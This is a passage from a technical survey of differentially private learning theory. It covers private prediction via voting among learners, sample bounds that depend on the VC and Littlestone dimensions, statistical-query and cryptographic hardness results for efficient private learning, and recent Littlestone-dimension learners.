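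The two reservoirs are needed for privacy. Relabelling hides a person's label but leaves their point in the active sample, so that sample is not a private output. But after two rounds, the active sample again consists of records from the other reservoir. With respect to one reservoir, each pair of rounds is therefore a private step with a constant privacy parameter. Each step uses only a random fraction q of the reservoir, which lowers the step's parameter to order q. By advanced composition, about k/2 such steps have a total ε of order q√k, up to a factor that depends on δ. So q can be about ε/√k, and the reservoirs must be about √k/ε times as large as the active sample.

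If v is the VC dimension of C and M is the number of examples that the procedure needs at error τ, the whole learner needs about

(√k/ε) · max(kv/α, M)

examples, up to logarithmic factors. The constants are enormous. In the privacy proof, the full dataset is about 97,000·√(k·ln(2/δ))/ε times as large as the active sample, which is 1.2 million times for k = 10, δ = 10^(−6) and ε = 1.

For Boolean combinations, suppose each of the k classes has a proper private learner that needs at most M examples at error of order α/k. The 2020 construction needs about kM/ε examples for these learners, and Karni and Tsfadia's needs about √k·M/ε. The term that depends on the VC dimension v falls from k³·v/α² at constant ε to k^1.5·v/(αε), where v in the new bound is the largest VC dimension among the combined class and its parts. For k = 9, α = 0.05 and ε = 1, these terms are about 292,000v and 540v, ignoring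 constants. The 2020 theorem also covers improper learners. Karni and Tsfadia think their method may extend to them but have not proved it.

A perfect fit helps with halfspaces for a second reason. The earlier learners also chose one coefficient at a time, scoring each value by the number of examples that its best completion labels correctly, and an imperfect choice could make the next score no longer quasi-concave. This cannot happen if some completion z* fits every example. Take any value u of the next coefficient, with its best completion, and move in a straight line towards z*. Since z* labels every example correctly, all points on the line correctly label the examples that the completion of u does. The score therefore never falls on the way from u to the corresponding coefficient of z*, so it is quasi-concave.

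As a result, the learner no longer needs the convex hulls of Kaplan and colleagues. Without them, each coefficient may have an error of about α/d instead of α/d², where d is now the number of dimensions. Because the data fit perfectly, a block of about d²/α examples is enough, instead of about d⁵/α². Composition adds a factor of √d. With L values per coordinate, the learner of Karni and Tsfadia needs about d^2.5·log* L/(εα) examples if it uses the interior-point method of Nissim and colleagues. With the general quasi-concave optimiser of Cohen and colleagues, it needs about d^1.5·(d + 2^(log* L))/(εα).

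For ten features of 16 bits and constant α and ε, the second bound is smaller, at about 820 compared with 5,060 for the best earlier bound. The remaining gap to the lower bounds is mostly in the dependence on d, and Karni and Tsfadia leave open how much of that gap is unavoidable under privacy.

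## 2018 to 2026: private predictions instead of a private model

A private learner publishes its hypothesis, so the privacy guarantee has to cover its labels for all points of the domain at once. But many organisations never publish their models. A credit bureau, for example, answers requests about individual people and keeps the model on its own servers. Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, asked how many examples a learner needs when only its answers have to be private.

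Keeping the model secret does not by itself protect the training data. Dwork and Feldman cite attacks in which people with ordinary access to Google's and Amazon's prediction services could infer whether a given record was in the training data. They therefore require the answers to be differentially private. A private prediction algorithm receives a sample S and a query point x and outputs one label. For every fixed x, the label must be (ε, δ)-private with respect to S. The definition does not protect x. The error is the probability of a wrong label on a new random point, over the choice of the point and the algorithm's randomness.

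### A vote among ordinary learners

Their basic method turns any ordinary learner into a private predictor:

1. Split the sample at random into r equal parts, where r is 6·ln(4/α)/ε, rounded up.
2. Run the ordinary learner on each part, with error α/4 and failure probability β/r.
3. For a query x, count how many of the r hypotheses vote for each label. Answer with a random label, giving each label a weight of e^(ε·votes/2).

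One record affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. This shifts the ratio of the two weights by a factor of at most e^ε, so the answer is purely ε-private.

To bound the error, suppose every hypothesis has error at most α/4. Then at most a 3α/4 fraction of new points are mislabeled by a third or more of the hypotheses. On every other point the correct label leads by at least r/3 votes, so the algorithm answers wrongly with probability at most e^(−εr/6) ≤ α/4. The total error is therefore at most α.

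The private learner built from global stability also trains on disjoint samples, but many of its runs have to output the same hypothesis. For private prediction, the hypotheses only have to agree on the label of x, and accurate hypotheses agree on most points.

The predictor needs r times as many examples as an ordinary learner. With d again for the VC dimension, that is of order

(d + log(r/β)) · log(1/α)/(αε).

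This bound does not depend on the size of the domain or the Littlestone dimension. Thresholds over the whole numbers therefore have a private predictor, even though they have no private learner. With α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the predictor uses 45 parts of 300 examples each, or 13,500 in total. The 2008 learner needs fewer examples than this on domains of up to about 2^426 points.

Dwork and Feldman also proved that every private predictor needs at least d/(32αε) examples, even if δ is as large as ε/3. Their proof uses d shattered points with random labels. If the points are equally likely and the sample has at most d/(8ε) examples, a given point often occurs at most 1/(4ε) times. Flipping the labels of these copies changes so few records that the answer at this point hardly changes, although the correct answer is now the opposite. The factor 1/α comes from making most of the points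 rare, as in the non-private lower bound.

For thresholds, a predictor that doesn't use voting needs far fewer examples. To answer a query x, it goes through the examples below x in increasing order and keeps a running probability of answering 1, which starts at 1/2 and always stays between α and 1 − α. Each example with label 1 raises the probability by a factor of about e^ε, and each example with label 0 lowers it by about the same factor. In a large sample labelled by a threshold, the probability is 1 − α just below the true threshold. Above the threshold, on the order of ln(1/α)/ε examples with label 0 bring it down to α, so only points in that short stretch get unreliable answers. At ε = 0.5, the theorem gives an average error of at most 10% with 1,384 examples, whatever the size of the domain.

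### Noisy labels

In the agnostic setting, the hypotheses in the vote may disagree on most points. Two concepts that each err on 30% of points can disagree with each other on 60% of them, and a majority vote may be worse than either. Dwork and Feldman instead added Laplace noise to the share of hypotheses that vote 1, and answered 1 with the resulting probability. With about 1/(αε) parts, the noise reduces accuracy by only α. Each part needs about d/α² examples, so the total is about d/(α³ε).

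Dagan and Feldman (2019), in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*, improved this bound with two algorithms. One of them takes a random part of the sample and lists one concept for every labelling of the points in it. It then uses the exponential mechanism on the whole sample to choose a concept from the list, and labels x with that concept. A learner could not publish the concept itself, because a record that falls into the random part can change the whole list, and the proof would allow a δ far above 1/n. A single label is easier to protect because, if the random part is small enough, one record changes the probability of each answer by at most εα. The algorithm then flips its answer with probability α, so both answers have probability at least α. An absolute change of εα is therefore a relative change of at most ε, which makes the prediction purely private.

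Their other algorithm relabels the whole sample with the chosen concept and runs the 2018 vote on these clean labels. If one record in the random part changes, a concept on the old list and a concept on the new list that agree on the rest of that part must also agree on all but an α/d fraction of the whole sample. This requires about d²/α examples in the random part, which is why the bound contains d².

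Li and colleagues removed the extra factor of d by using the score from their realizable-to-agnostic conversion. With that score, two concepts can agree on the random part and disagree elsewhere without harm, so about d/α examples are enough for that part. They relabel the random part and hold the 2018 vote on it. The accuracy proof for their learner relied on a private hypothesis being unable to memorise its sample, which does not carry over to prediction because only a single answer is private. They therefore let every voter be a concept in C that fits its block perfectly, and the VC bound then guarantees accuracy for all possible relabellings at once.

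The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Agnostic private prediction | Order of the number of examples | d = 10, α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dwork and Feldman | d/(α³ε) | 800,000 |
| Dagan and Feldman, flipped answers | d/(α²ε) | 40,000 |
| Dagan and Feldman, relabelling | d²/(αε) + d/α² | 24,000 |
| Li and colleagues | d/(αε) + d/α² | 6,000 |

The last bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors, because private prediction needs order d/(αε) examples even with clean labels, and agnostic learning needs order d/α² even without privacy.

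### Many queries

All these bounds are for one answer. If the algorithm must answer q queries, composition requires a privacy parameter of only about ε/√q for each answer, so the sample has to grow by a factor of about √q. Answering 10,000 queries therefore takes about 100 times as many examples. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, calls the resulting limit on the number of answers an inference budget. In experiments, *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) found that training a private model often gives a better balance of privacy and accuracy than protecting the predictions of a non-private one.

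In *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability*, Raef Bassily, Om Thakkar and Abhradeep Thakurta reduced the privacy loss by counting only close votes against the privacy budget. If 43 of 45 hypotheses vote 1, no single record can change the majority, so the majority label reveals almost nothing. The only remaining risk is that the algorithm reveals whether a vote was close. To limit this, it uses the sparse vector technique, which adds fresh noise to each vote's margin and compares the result to a noisy cut-off that stays the same over a long run of queries. Changing one record shifts every margin by at most a small fixed amount, and shifting the cut-off by that amount compensates for all of these changes at once. A whole run of clear votes therefore causes about as much privacy loss as a single comparison.

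Suppose the queries come from the same distribution as the sample, and some concept fits the labels. With k parts, each hypothesis has an error α of order kd/n, so about αq of the q votes are close. Composition over the close votes requires k of order √(αq). Together, these two conditions give

n of order d·√(q/α),

compared with d·√q/α if every answer costs the same. With a sample of 1,000d examples, one can answer about 10,000 queries with an error of about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. A non-private learner would have an error of about 0.1%.

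The answers can also be used to train a model. An ordinary learner trains on about d/α² unlabeled public points, with the answers as their labels. By post-processing, the new model is safe to publish and can answer any number of further queries. Setting q = d/α² in the formula gives d^1.5/α^1.5 private examples. In the agnostic setting, the method needs about d^1.5/α^2.5 private examples, and the final error may be a constant multiple of OPT + α.

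### Answering without limit

Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023) proved in *Private Everlasting Prediction* that a private predictor that answers an unlimited number of queries using only its training sample needs at least as many examples as a private learner. On a finite domain, this is because someone could ask for the label of every point, and the list of answers would be a hypothesis with the same privacy guarantee. The lower bounds for private learning therefore apply to these predictors, and none exists for thresholds over the whole numbers.

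The predictor needs new information, and the queries are a natural source. If they come from the same distribution as the sample, they are new unlabelled examples. But an answer may then reveal something about earlier queries, which can be as sensitive as the training data, for example when patients submit their medical details to get a prediction. Naor and colleagues therefore require the sequence of answers to protect both the training sample and the queries. A query may affect its own answer but must have almost no effect on the others. These protections must hold even against an adversary who chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. The predictions have to be accurate only if the queries come from the same distribution as the sample.

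Their construction works in rounds:

1. Split the current labelled set, of size s, into about s/d parts and train an ordinary classifier on each.
2. Answer queries by a noisy majority vote in which mainly the close votes use up privacy. About (s/d)² queries fit into one round.
3. Relabel the queries of this round with a concept in C, using the method from LabelBoost. They become the labelled set for the next round.

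The relabelling is necessary because the next round needs data that some concept in C fits, and the answers may not fit any. The set grows from one round to the next only if (s/d)² is larger than s, that is, if s is larger than d². For d = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, a set of 200 examples grows to 400, 1,600, 25,600 and then 6.5 million, while a set of 90 shrinks to 81 and keeps shrinking. The initial sample must therefore be of order d², up to logarithmic factors, and no further labels are needed. For thresholds, a constant number of labelled examples is enough, even on an infinite domain.

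Because the predictor learns from its queries, an attacker could try to corrupt it by submitting misleading ones. Naor and colleagues point out that it could learn from separate unlabelled samples instead, and protect those. In 2023, it was an open question whether order d labelled examples are enough. In *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024), Uri Stemmer strengthened the definition so that a few queries from outside the distribution cannot spoil later answers, and reduced the number of examples needed for certain classes.

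### Queries from an adversary

If someone deliberately asks about points where the hypotheses disagree, almost every vote may be close, and the sparse vector technique helps little. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) limits the number of close votes by making the hypotheses agree over time. When a vote is close, the algorithm answers with a fair coin toss. From then on, it considers only concepts that give this point the announced label, and for each part of the sample it picks the one with the fewest mistakes on that part.

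If the adversary fixes all q queries in advance but reveals them one at a time, the class can label these q points in at most (eq/d)^d ways, by the Sauer–Shelah bound. Each coin toss eliminates at least half of the remaining labellings with probability at least 1/2. After on the order of d·log q close votes, typically only one labelling is left, and all later votes are unanimous.

The coin may well choose the wrong label, which eliminates the target concept. But because the vote was close, some accurate hypotheses had already given the point that label, so a good concept remains and each close vote adds only a small error. To keep the sum of these errors below α, each part needs about d³·log² q examples. The algorithm needs about √d·log^1.5 q parts, so the total is about d^3.5·log^3.5 q examples. For d = 10, ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, this is smaller than d·√q only if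 there are more than about 10^17 queries.

An adversary who chooses queries in response to the answers is harder, because there is no fixed list of points on which to count labellings. Yan solved this case for halfspaces. In the space of coefficients, each query corresponds to a hyperplane separating the halfspaces that label it 1 from those that label it 0. After a close vote, the algorithm restricts all later hypotheses to this hyperplane, which lowers the dimension by one. At most d + 1 close votes can occur before a single hypothesis is left. The algorithm needs about d^5.5·log q examples, even when the coordinates are arbitrary real numbers, a setting in which no private learner exists.

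The table treats α, β, ε and δ as constants and omits smaller logarithmic factors. Yan credits the third bound to a 2020 paper by Anupama Nandi and Raef Bassily.

| Who chooses the queries | What is private | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, q queries, by composition | training sample | d·√q |
| Anyone, but all q queries are known at the start | training sample | d·log q |
| The distribution of the sample, no limit | training sample | d^1.5 |
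| The distribution of the sample, no limit | training sample and queries | d² |
| An adversary who fixes q queries in advance | training sample | d^3.5·log^3.5 q |
| An adversary who reacts to the answers, for halfspaces | training sample | d^5.5·log q |

For the second bound, the algorithm lists one concept for each labelling of the known queries, as the semi-private learner does with public points. As of February 2026, it was still open whether a bound that grows only logarithmically in q holds for every class when the adversary adapts its queries to earlier answers, and whether one can protect the queries at the same time.

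### What the user gives up

Someone who receives a hypothesis can run it on their own computer, examine it, pass it on, and use it as often as they like. With private prediction, users have to send every query to the operator and trust the operator with it. Even the everlasting predictor protects queries only from people who see the other answers, not from the operator. The operator must never reveal the underlying models, because ordinary learners trained them without privacy protection. Answers are random, so in the basic scheme the same question can get different answers.

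Naor and colleagues mention one advantage of keeping the model secret. For some tasks, an accurate model has to memorise parts of its training data, which a private hypothesis cannot do. A predictor may do so because nobody sees its model.

*Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (Lyu, 2025) compares publishing private hypotheses with releasing only private predictions in online learning, where an adversary may choose the examples and the aim is to make few mistakes over q rounds. For some classes, any private algorithm that publishes a complete hypothesis in every round makes a number of mistakes that grows with log q. An algorithm that reveals only its next prediction can avoid this growth. However, Lyu's learner shows that, in terms of the Littlestone dimension, publishing hypotheses increases the number of mistakes at most polynomially.

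## 2005 to 2024: the running time of the generic constructions

A private predictor that takes a vote among ordinary learners is about as fast as those learners. Most constructions that publish a hypothesis are far slower, because they search a list of candidates that can be exponentially long. Sample complexity does not measure this difference in running time. Learning theorists call a learner efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the examples, the length of the target's description, 1/α and 1/β, and also with 1/ε if the learner is private.

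### Where the time goes

The generic private learner of 2008 computes a weight for every concept in the class. The class of parity functions on d bits has 2^d concepts, one for each secret string r of d bits. The function for r labels a point x with 1 if the number of positions where r and x both have a 1 is odd. For d = 100, α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the learner needs only 3,269 examples, but it has to check all 2^100 concepts against each example. That is about 4 × 10^33 checks, which would take about 130 million years at 10^18 checks per second.

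The structure of some classes makes this search unnecessary. All thresholds between two neighbouring examples make the same number of mistakes, so 1,139 examples divide the 2^32 thresholds into at most 1,140 groups. The learner can choose a group with probability proportional to its size times the weight its members share, and then pick a random member.

Learners that list one concept for every labelling of some points, such as LabelBoost, are also fast for thresholds, because m points have only m + 1 labellings. But in ten dimensions, halfspaces can label 1,000 points in about 5 × 10^23 ways. The learner from synthetic points is slower still, because it first scores every possible dataset of k records. With k = 100 and a domain of 2^32 points, there are 2^3,200 such datasets.

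The learners based on the Littlestone dimension have a different problem, which is computing the dimension itself. The standard online learner compares the Littlestone dimensions of two groups of concepts before every prediction, so it needs this calculation even to evaluate its hypothesis at one point. To decide whether a class realises a mistake tree of depth k, the obvious method tries every point as the root, splits the concepts by their label there, and checks both groups for trees of depth k − 1. This can take (2|X|)^k checks, or about 5 × 10^29 for 1,000 points and k = 9. Bun, Cohen and Desai (2024), in *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning*, note that the first learner with a polynomial sample bound in the Littlestone dimension also computes the dimension of many subclasses, and that researchers believe computing it is hard in general.

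### Learning from noisy averages

An efficient route to private learning predates the 2008 learner. In 1993 Kearns introduced the statistical query model, in which a learner asks yes-or-no questions about labelled examples instead of seeing the examples themselves. For each question, it receives the probability that the answer is "yes" for a random example, with an error of at most a chosen tolerance τ. Kearns wanted algorithms that tolerate noise, and he proved that any class that is efficiently learnable in this model is also efficiently learnable when some labels are wrong at random.

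Blum, Dwork and colleagues (2005), in *Practical Privacy*, observed that such an algorithm needs only counts, and that one record changes a count by at most 1. A private version therefore answers each query with the count in the sample plus random noise, and it is efficient if the original algorithm is. The paper gives private versions of several standard methods, including the perceptron, which finds a separating plane, and k-means clustering. It predates the modern definition of differential privacy. Its own definition limits how much the answers can change an attacker's beliefs about one record, but the same noise also gives differential privacy.

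For q queries under pure privacy, each count gets Laplace noise of scale q/ε, because the privacy losses add up. Under approximate privacy, the noise grows only with √q. The table gives the number of examples needed to answer q queries, all fixed in advance, to tolerance τ with probability 1 − β. The last column uses explicit constants and sets β = 0.05, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^(−9).

| Privacy | Order of the number of examples | q = 1,000, τ = 0.01 |
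|---|---|---|
| None | log(q/β)/τ² | 53,000 |
| Approximate | log(q/β)/τ² + √(q·log(1/δ))·log(q/β)/(ετ) | 880,000 |
| Pure | log(q/β)/τ² + q·log(q/β)/(ετ) | 4.2 million |

Even without privacy, a count from n random examples has a sampling error of order √n. Answering q counts under approximate privacy adds noise of order √q/ε to each, up to logarithms, which is small next to the sampling error as long as q is well below n.

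If queries depend on earlier answers, later ones may overfit the sample. The simplest remedy is to use a fresh block of examples for every query. Each example then affects only one answer, so the noise does not have to grow with q, but the total number of examples is of order q·log(q/β)·(1/τ² + 1/(ετ)).

A threshold learner is an example of the conversion. It queries the share of examples with label 1, then uses binary search to find a t for which the share of points that are at most t nearly matches it. On 2^32 points with α = 0.1, 34 queries with a tolerance of 0.025 are enough. With β = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the purely private version needs about 39,000 examples, compared with 1,139 for the exponential mechanism.

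The local model has no trusted data collector. Each person randomises their own record, as in Warner's survey, and sends only the result. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues found that a class is learnable from polynomially many people in this model exactly when it is learnable from polynomially many statistical queries.

In the local model, each person adds noise to their own answer to a query, and the learner averages the results. The error from the noise is of order 1/(ε√n), compared with 1/(εn) when a trusted collector adds the noise. If each query uses a new group of people, q queries require on the order of q·log(q/β)/(ε²τ²) people in total.

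For the converse, a statistical query algorithm has to simulate a random person's message. It draws a message w by running the randomiser on a fixed dummy record, then uses a query to estimate how likely a random person is to send w. It accepts w with probability proportional to the ratio of this likelihood to the likelihood of w under the dummy record, and otherwise draws again. Privacy keeps the ratio between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so the algorithm needs only on the order of e^ε attempts on average.

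### Parity functions

Learning parities with statistical queries takes a number of queries exponential in d, and therefore exponentially many people in the local model. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of the domain, so when the points are uniformly random, a typical query has nearly the same answer for almost all parities.

A learner that sees the examples can do much better. Each example gives one linear equation, modulo 2, for the unknown bits of r. Gaussian elimination solves the equations quickly, and any solution from (d·ln 2 + ln(1/β))/α examples is accurate enough. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues made this method private:

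1. With probability 1/2, stop and output a failure symbol.
2. Keep each example with probability ε/4 and discard the rest.
3. Solve the equations from the remaining examples by Gaussian elimination.
4. Output the parity function of a random solution, or the failure symbol if there is none.

Adding an equation to a system leaves the set of solutions unchanged, halves it, or makes it empty. Keeping a given record therefore at most doubles the probability that the learner outputs any particular solution. The learner keeps the record with probability p = ε/4, so the record can raise the overall probability of that output by a factor of at most 1 + 2p/(1 − p), which is at most e^ε for ε up to 1/2. If the new equation makes the set empty, the learner fails, but step 1 makes it fail with probability at least 1/2 on every dataset, so the failure probability changes by no more than the same factor.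 The learner is therefore purely ε-private.

A single run succeeds with probability at least 1/4 when n is at least (8/(εα))·(d·ln 2 + ln 4). For d = 100, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, this bound is 11,312 examples. The learner keeps about 1,400 of them, and elimination takes about 14 million bit operations. To succeed with probability 1 − β, the full learner repeats the run on separate data and selects a good hypothesis, which takes on the order of d·log(1/β)/(αε) examples in total.

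The method does not extend to noisy labels. Learning parities from noisy labels seems so hard, even without privacy, that cryptographers have built schemes on the assumption that it is. Private learning therefore differs from learning with noise, although both require an algorithm that does not depend too much on any single example.

### Encrypted thresholds

Statistical queries and Gaussian elimination are essentially the only known methods for efficient learning, and both have private versions. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues therefore asked whether every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently learnable with privacy.

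A 2014 idea of Kobbi Nissim's suggests why the answer might be no. Let H be a cryptographic hash function for which, even given several inputs with the same hash value, no efficient algorithm can find another. Each concept is described by a point x and gives label 1 to all points with the same hash value as x. Without privacy, a learner can output any example with label 1 as the description. An efficient private learner cannot, because any correct description it finds must be one of its own examples, and outputting an example would violate privacy. But it can avoid the problem by publishing the hash value instead, so the argument covers only learners that must describe their hypothesis by a point.

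In *Order-Revealing Encryption and the Hardness of Private Learning* (2015), Bun and Zhandry constructed a concept class that has no efficient private learner, whatever form the learner's output takes. They used an encryption scheme that lets anyone compare two encrypted numbers but reveals nothing else about them. The points are encrypted numbers, and each concept labels a point 1 if the number inside is below a secret threshold.

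Suppose a clinic encrypts the ages in the hearing test this way. An ordinary learner finds the largest encrypted age with label 1 and publishes the rule "label 1 if the encrypted age is at most this one". With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, it needs 30 examples. The learner never decrypts anyone's age, but its output contains one participant's encrypted record.

To prove that no efficient private learner exists, Bun and Zhandry take n random numbers and a threshold in the middle of the range. An accurate hypothesis must label encryptions of small numbers 1 more often than encryptions of large numbers. In the sorted list of examples, this frequency must therefore drop by at least order 1/n at some example i, between the numbers just below it and those just above it. Without example i, the learner has no encrypted number that separates these two groups, so an efficient learner that still produced the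 drop would break the encryption.

A drop at example i thus reveals that i was in the sample. On the full sample, there is a particular example where a drop occurs with probability at least about (1 − β)/n, but when that example is missing, the probability of a drop there is almost zero. This contradicts differential privacy whenever δ is somewhat smaller than 1/n.

The theorem assumes that a secure scheme exists in which comparisons are correct even for malformed encrypted numbers, because a learner must work for every distribution. Bun and Zhandry build one from strong cryptographic tools, such as program obfuscation, and proofs that an encrypted number is well formed.

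The hardness applies only to publishing a hypothesis. The vote among ordinary learners gives an efficient private predictor for the same class, because each learner can use the fast comparison rule.

### Efficient online learning is not enough

The equivalence between private and online learnability does not cover running time. An efficient online learner is easy to turn into an efficient ordinary learner by feeding it random examples. One might hope for an equally efficient conversion to private learning.

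Encrypted thresholds do not settle this, because they have no efficient online learner either. Binary search needs the middle of the remaining range, which comparisons alone do not reveal. In 2024, Bun and colleagues changed the encryption so that anyone can also roughly compare gaps between numbers. For any three numbers in order, anyone can tell whether the gap between the lower two is smaller than the gap between the upper two, after rounding the base-2 logarithm of each gap down to a whole number.

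This is enough for an approximate binary search. The learner keeps the largest number with label 1 and the smallest with label 0, and gives any new number between them the label of the closer one. Each mistake lowers the rounded logarithm of the gap between these two numbers by at least 1, so the learner makes at most d + 4 mistakes on d-bit numbers.

The extra information could also help a private learner. Revealing the distances themselves, even approximately, would make efficient private learning possible. With the rounded comparisons, removing one example may no longer be enough to hide the difference between numbers just below and just above that example. Bun and colleagues prove that removing at most about 50·log² n examples is enough. Group privacy handles that many changes if ε is small, and subsampling extends the result to ε = 1.

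Under the paper's assumptions, no efficient learner for this class with α = β = 1/4 is (1, 1/(4n))-private. The proof relies on encryption schemes that can reveal any chosen efficiently computable function of the encrypted data and nothing more, a standard form of zero-knowledge proof, and a conjecture about functions that take exponential time to compute. In 2020 Mark Bun had already shown that another class has an efficient private learner but no efficient online learner, so neither kind of efficient learning implies the other.

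### What hardness means for the number of examples

Neither hardness result gives a new lower bound on sample complexity. With unlimited time, a learner can find a key that fits the public part of the encryption, decrypt the examples and learn an ordinary threshold. Bun and Zhandry show that this takes only polynomially many statistical queries, so polynomially many private examples are enough. The class from 2024 has Littlestone dimension at most d + 4, and the known sample bounds are polynomial in that dimension. The hardness results do imply that an efficient learner cannot make up for limited time with more data, because they exclude every polynomial sample size.

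For some classes, efficient private learning is possible but requires more examples than slow private learning. In 2010, Beimel, Kasiviswanathan and Nissim proved this for proper learners under pure privacy, assuming that strong pseudorandom generators exist. These generators turn short random strings into long ones that no efficient algorithm can tell from random. For any function ℓ(d) that grows faster than log d, there is a class on d-bit points for which a slow learner needs only order ℓ(d) examples, while every efficient learner needs order d. If ℓ(d) = (log2 d)² and d = 1,000, that is about 100 examples compared with 1,000, ignoring constants.

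## 2020 to October 2026: from doubly exponential to nearly linear in the Littlestone dimension

The first private learner for every class of finite Littlestone dimension d needed a number of examples doubly exponential in d, because it relied on one improbable hypothesis recurring in independent runs. Three later learners either find a common hypothesis with far fewer examples or do without one. Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues reduced the bound to about d^6 in *Sample-efficient proper PAC learning with approximate differential privacy* (2020). Lyu reached about d^5 in 2025, and Moran and Yan reached order d log d in October 2026.

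The table gives their bounds for the realizable setting, where v is the VC dimension, which is at most d. The last column shows the value of each bound at d = v = 10, α = β = 0.05, ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), ignoring constants.

| Learner | Order of the number of examples | Proper? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghazi and colleagues | d^5·v·log²(d/(αβεδ))/(α²ε) | yes | 200 billion |
| Lyu | d^5·log(1/(βδ))/(αε), up to further logarithms | after a conversion | 34 million |
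| Moran and Yan | (d·log(d/(αεδ)) + log(1/β))/(αε) | no | 3,900 |

### Irreducible classes

Fixing the label of a point x splits a class G into the concepts that label x as 0 and those that label it as 1. At most one part can have the same Littlestone dimension as G, because otherwise placing x above a full-depth mistake tree for each part would give a tree deeper than G's dimension allows. Ghazi and colleagues call G irreducible if, for every x, one part has the same dimension as G.

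Point functions on the whole numbers are irreducible. They have Littlestone dimension 1, and for any x, the functions that are 0 at x still have dimension 1. Thresholds on the points 1 to 7 have dimension 3 and are reducible, because their values at the point 4 split them into two sets of four thresholds, each with dimension 2.

To label a point x, the online hypothesis of G splits G by the label its functions give x and picks the label whose part has the larger Littlestone dimension, as the standard online learner would. For the class of point functions, this hypothesis is 0 everywhere.

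Irreducibility makes this hypothesis stable. Suppose G contains an irreducible class G′ of the same dimension. At every x, one part of G′ keeps the full dimension, so the part of G that contains it does too. G, G′ and every class between them therefore have the same online hypothesis.

Ghazi and colleagues apply this to the class of concepts whose error on the sample is below a cut-off. With enough examples, sample errors and true errors differ by at most a small γ. The class of concepts with true error at most a then contains the class with sample error at most a − γ and is contained in the class with sample error at most a + γ. If the smaller of these two sample classes is irreducible and both have the same dimension, the online hypothesis computed from the sample is the same as the one for the class with true error at most a. That hypothesis depends only on the distribution, so almost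 every sample leads to the same one.

If the dimensions differ, the learner lowers the cut-off and tries again, which can happen at most d times. All these cut-offs have to fit below α, so γ must be about α/d, and achieving that precision takes about d²v/α² examples.

If the smaller class is reducible, some point splits it into two parts of lower dimension, and the learner continues with both. The splitting point depends on the sample, so the learner stops only at classes that keep their full dimension along some path of every tree of k points. It doubles k at every stage so that k exceeds the number of labels fixed so far. The splits that another sample would have caused then leave the hypothesis unchanged.

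The splitting gives each sample a list of candidate hypotheses, of length at most exponential in about d². With high probability, the list contains at least one of d + 1 hypotheses that depend only on the distribution. Among m samples, one of these hypotheses must therefore appear on at least m/(d + 1) lists. A relative of the stable histogram can find it privately if it appears on more than about log(list length)/ε lists, or d²/ε. So m has to be about d³/ε, and with d²v/α² examples per sample, the total is d^5·v/(α²ε) examples, up to logarithms.

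The chosen hypothesis is also accurate. If it mislabelled many examples in one of the samples, the class behind it would contain a concept that makes the same mistakes, because that class keeps its dimension when we fix many labels. But that can't happen, since the learner kept only concepts that make few mistakes.

### Turning the hypothesis into a concept

The online hypothesis h need not belong to C, so this learner is improper. Ghazi and colleagues made it proper with an argument from game theory.

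For any distribution over points, some concept in C agrees with h on almost all points. By the VC bound, a concept that matches h on a large enough random sample does so. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives a single mixture of concepts that disagrees with h with probability at most α at every point. A random draw of order 2^v/α² concepts from this mixture approximates it everywhere, so for every distribution over points this short list contains a concept close to h.

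The list depends only on h, which is already private, so the exponential mechanism can choose from it using fresh data. This step takes on the order of (v + log(1/α) + log(1/β))/(αε) examples.

Olivier Bousquet, Roi Livni and Shay Moran had shown that a class with a proper private learner also allows a private release that estimates the error of every concept on a dataset. Together with an earlier lower bound, the new proper learner implies that such a release exists exactly when the Littlestone dimension d is finite. The number of records needed is polynomial in d and in the dual Littlestone dimension, which is the Littlestone dimension after points and concepts swap roles. The dual dimension is finite whenever d is, but the known bound on it is doubly exponential in d.

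### Agree or make progress

Lyu kept irreducibility and reduced the number of examples by a factor of about d/α. The learner divides the data into chunks and keeps, for each chunk, the concepts whose error on that chunk is below a cut-off. The cut-off is multiplied by 1 − 1/(2d) at each stage. Low error rates fluctuate less than high ones, so about d³/α examples per chunk make the errors on different chunks agree to within this factor. A concept that passes the next cut-off on one chunk therefore passes the current cut-off on every chunk. Ghazi and colleagues estimated all errors to the same absolute precision, which took d³/α² examples per chunk.

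In each stage, the learner splits each chunk's class into irreducible parts and lists the online hypotheses of those parts. Lyu proved that either some hypothesis appears on every chunk's list, or the concepts that all chunks kept form a simpler class, which splits into irreducible parts of lower dimension. In the second case, every chunk starts the next stage with a simpler class, because the lower cut-off leaves only concepts that every chunk had kept. The dimension can fall at most d times, so at some stage a hypothesis appears on every list.

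The learner checks for agreement with the sparse vector technique, so the failed stages use little privacy. It can also require half of the chunks to agree in a single stage, whereas the earlier learner was guaranteed agreement from only one list in d + 1. About d²·log(1/δ)/ε chunks of d³/α examples each are therefore enough, for a total of order d^5 examples, up to logarithms. Applying the minimax argument then makes the learner proper.

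### The structural exponential mechanism

Both of these learners split the data into chunks that must each be large enough to learn from, so the sample size they need is the number of chunks times the size of a chunk. Moran and Yan apply a version of the exponential mechanism once, to the whole sample. They report that they worked out the strategy and formulated the mechanism themselves, and derived the algorithms and proofs in interaction with OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro.

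Their candidates depend on the data, so replacing one record can remove a candidate from the list, as it removed the threshold 41 in the hearing test. If replacing one record could remove a candidate, the new mechanism gives that candidate a very small probability from the start.

Each candidate h has a score q(S, h) on the dataset S, for example the number of examples it labels correctly. It also has a rank ρ(h), a whole number that does not depend on the data. From a finite list Out(S), the mechanism outputs h with probability proportional to

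e^((ε/2)·(q(S, h) + λ·ρ(h))), where λ = 1 + (2/ε)·ln(8B/δ).

The constant B comes from the third condition below. At ε = 0.5, δ = 10^(−6) and B = 1, λ is 64.6, so one unit of rank has the same weight as about 65 correct examples.

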